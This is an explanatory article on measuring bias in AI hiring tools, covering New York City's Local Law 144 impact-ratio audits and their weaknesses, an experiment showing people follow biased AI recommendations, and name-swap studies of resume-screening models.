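More applicants would make the ratio more precise but would not reveal its cause. White applicants might score higher because they had more teaching experience, because the model favoured their names, or because of something else in their applications. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, GPT-3.5's impact ratios changed little. A simple classifier could still predict applicants' race and gender from the remaining text almost as well as before. Removing names therefore doesn't guarantee that race and gender won't affect a tool's scores.

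### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires impact ratios for software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The employer must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though other discrimination laws apply.

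*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains how the calculation works. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor uses each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate among the groups, for race, sex and combinations of the two.

An audit that compares the shares of each group scoring above the median can hide a gap at the cut-off an employer actually applies. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of that group and 54% of the other will score above the median, giving a ratio of 0.85, so the published audit would satisfy the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the rates are about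 8.3% and 11.7%, and the ratio is 0.70, which fails the rule.

### What the published audits contain

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, or they might have decided that the law does not cover it because recruiters give its score less weight than another factor. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different legal duties.

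Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, since a low impact ratio could help someone sue them. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all published ratios were above 0.8, and suggested that employers' discretion may explain this. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits of commercial tools, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit had 30 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one being that low would be about 70%.

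The data behind the ratios were often poor. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law allows an auditor to combine data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports on HireVue's hiring tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some results.

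Another 16% of reports used test data instead of real records. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group about the same chance of success, so the impact ratios tend towards 1 no matter how the real tool behaves.

Missing information was an even more common problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The employer that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women might also have had 20 applicants whose sex was unknown. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, depending on how many of the 20 advanced, and their impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00.

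With this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. The method is close to a worst case because it assigns all the missing applicants to whichever group is being examined. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. These percentages don't measure how many tools discriminated, but they do show that many published ratios are too uncertain to reassure an applicant.

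The city did little to correct these problems at first. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the recommended changes. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects the agency to be more aggressive in its enforcement generally.

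### People who follow biased recommendations

A hiring tool often recommends applicants to a recruiter, who makes the final choice. If the recruiter ignores the tool, its bias has no effect. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes a University of Washington experiment on how much people rely on such advice.

The 528 participants worked through 1,526 hiring scenarios covering 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three applicants to advance. Names suggested the applicants' races, and non-white applicants also belonged to groups such as an Asian student union. Beside each name, participants saw an AI recommendation on whether to interview the applicant.

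Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Even among people who rated the AI as poor or unimportant, choices shifted by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions with severe bias. Taking an implicit association test beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose applicants the AI disfavoured.

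The 90% is the highest result, not an average. If three of the five applicants were picked at random, each would be chosen 60% of the time. Norton's headline calls the participants recruiters, but the article does not give their occupations. Professionals with more time and responsibility for the outcome might rely on the AI less, while those facing hundreds of applications might rely on it more. Still, the experiment is good evidence that human review does not reliably remove a strong bias.

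It says less about the gaps of a few points that Gaebler and colleagues found. Suppose a tool recommends 55% of applicants with names like Emily's and 50% of those with names like Lakisha's. If recruiters respond only to the recommendation, the gap in interviews is

gap in interviews = gap in recommendations × (interview rate if recommended − interview rate if not)

If recruiters interview 80% of recommended applicants and 20% of the others, the 5-point gap in recommendations becomes a 3-point gap in interviews. If they interview 50% and 40%, the interview gap is half a point. Any preferences the recruiters themselves have could add to the gap or offset it.

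AI advice does not always make human bias worse. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who used ChatGPT to help with medical decisions, in which the chatbot neither introduced nor increased racial or gender bias. The clinicians may have used the advice differently, or the advice may have contained little bias. An auditor therefore needs to measure both the tool's recommendations and what its users do with them.

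### Comparing name swaps with recorded outcomes

Outcome data include effects that a name swap holds constant or leaves out, such as those of the applicant's work history, the cut-off and the recruiter's decision. But a name swap can reveal unfair treatment that an impact ratio hides. For example, suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 60 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and a tool selects 50 qualified people from each group because it penalises women's names. Both groups are selected at the same rate, so the impact ratio is 1.00, even though ten qualified women have lost their chance of an interview. Swapping the names on their applications would reveal the penalty.

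Employers rarely know for certain who is qualified. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, dealt with this by creating pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant 96% of the time. When two applicants were equally qualified, the models tested did not reliably decline to choose. For some jobs, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black applicants and women.

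It is also important to check whether a hiring tool picks suitable applicants, because one that chose at random would show no consistent preference for any name but would be useless for hiring. Castleman and colleagues note that LinkedIn and Greenhouse now sell screening features built on generative AI, and that LinkedIn's feature uses some OpenAI models. However, the researchers tested the underlying models, not those products.

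None of these studies compared a name-based score with logged outcomes from the same deployed system. Gaebler and colleagues came closest by applying both a name swap and impact ratios to one screening tool, but they built the tool themselves, and it made no actual hiring decisions. The Local Law 144 audits include real outcomes, but the law does not require a name swap.

An employer could run an experiment to test whether a name-swap audit predicts how names affect its tool's treatment of real applicants. It would first audit the tool using its own job ads and instructions. Then, for a random half of new applicants, it would hide names from the tool but not from recruiters. If the tool's response to names adds 3 percentage points to the gap in interview rates between groups, that gap should be 3 points smaller in the half with hidden names. With two equally large groups and a quarter of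 applicants getting interviews, the employer would need about 26,000 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Other employers would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether such audits are accurate in general.
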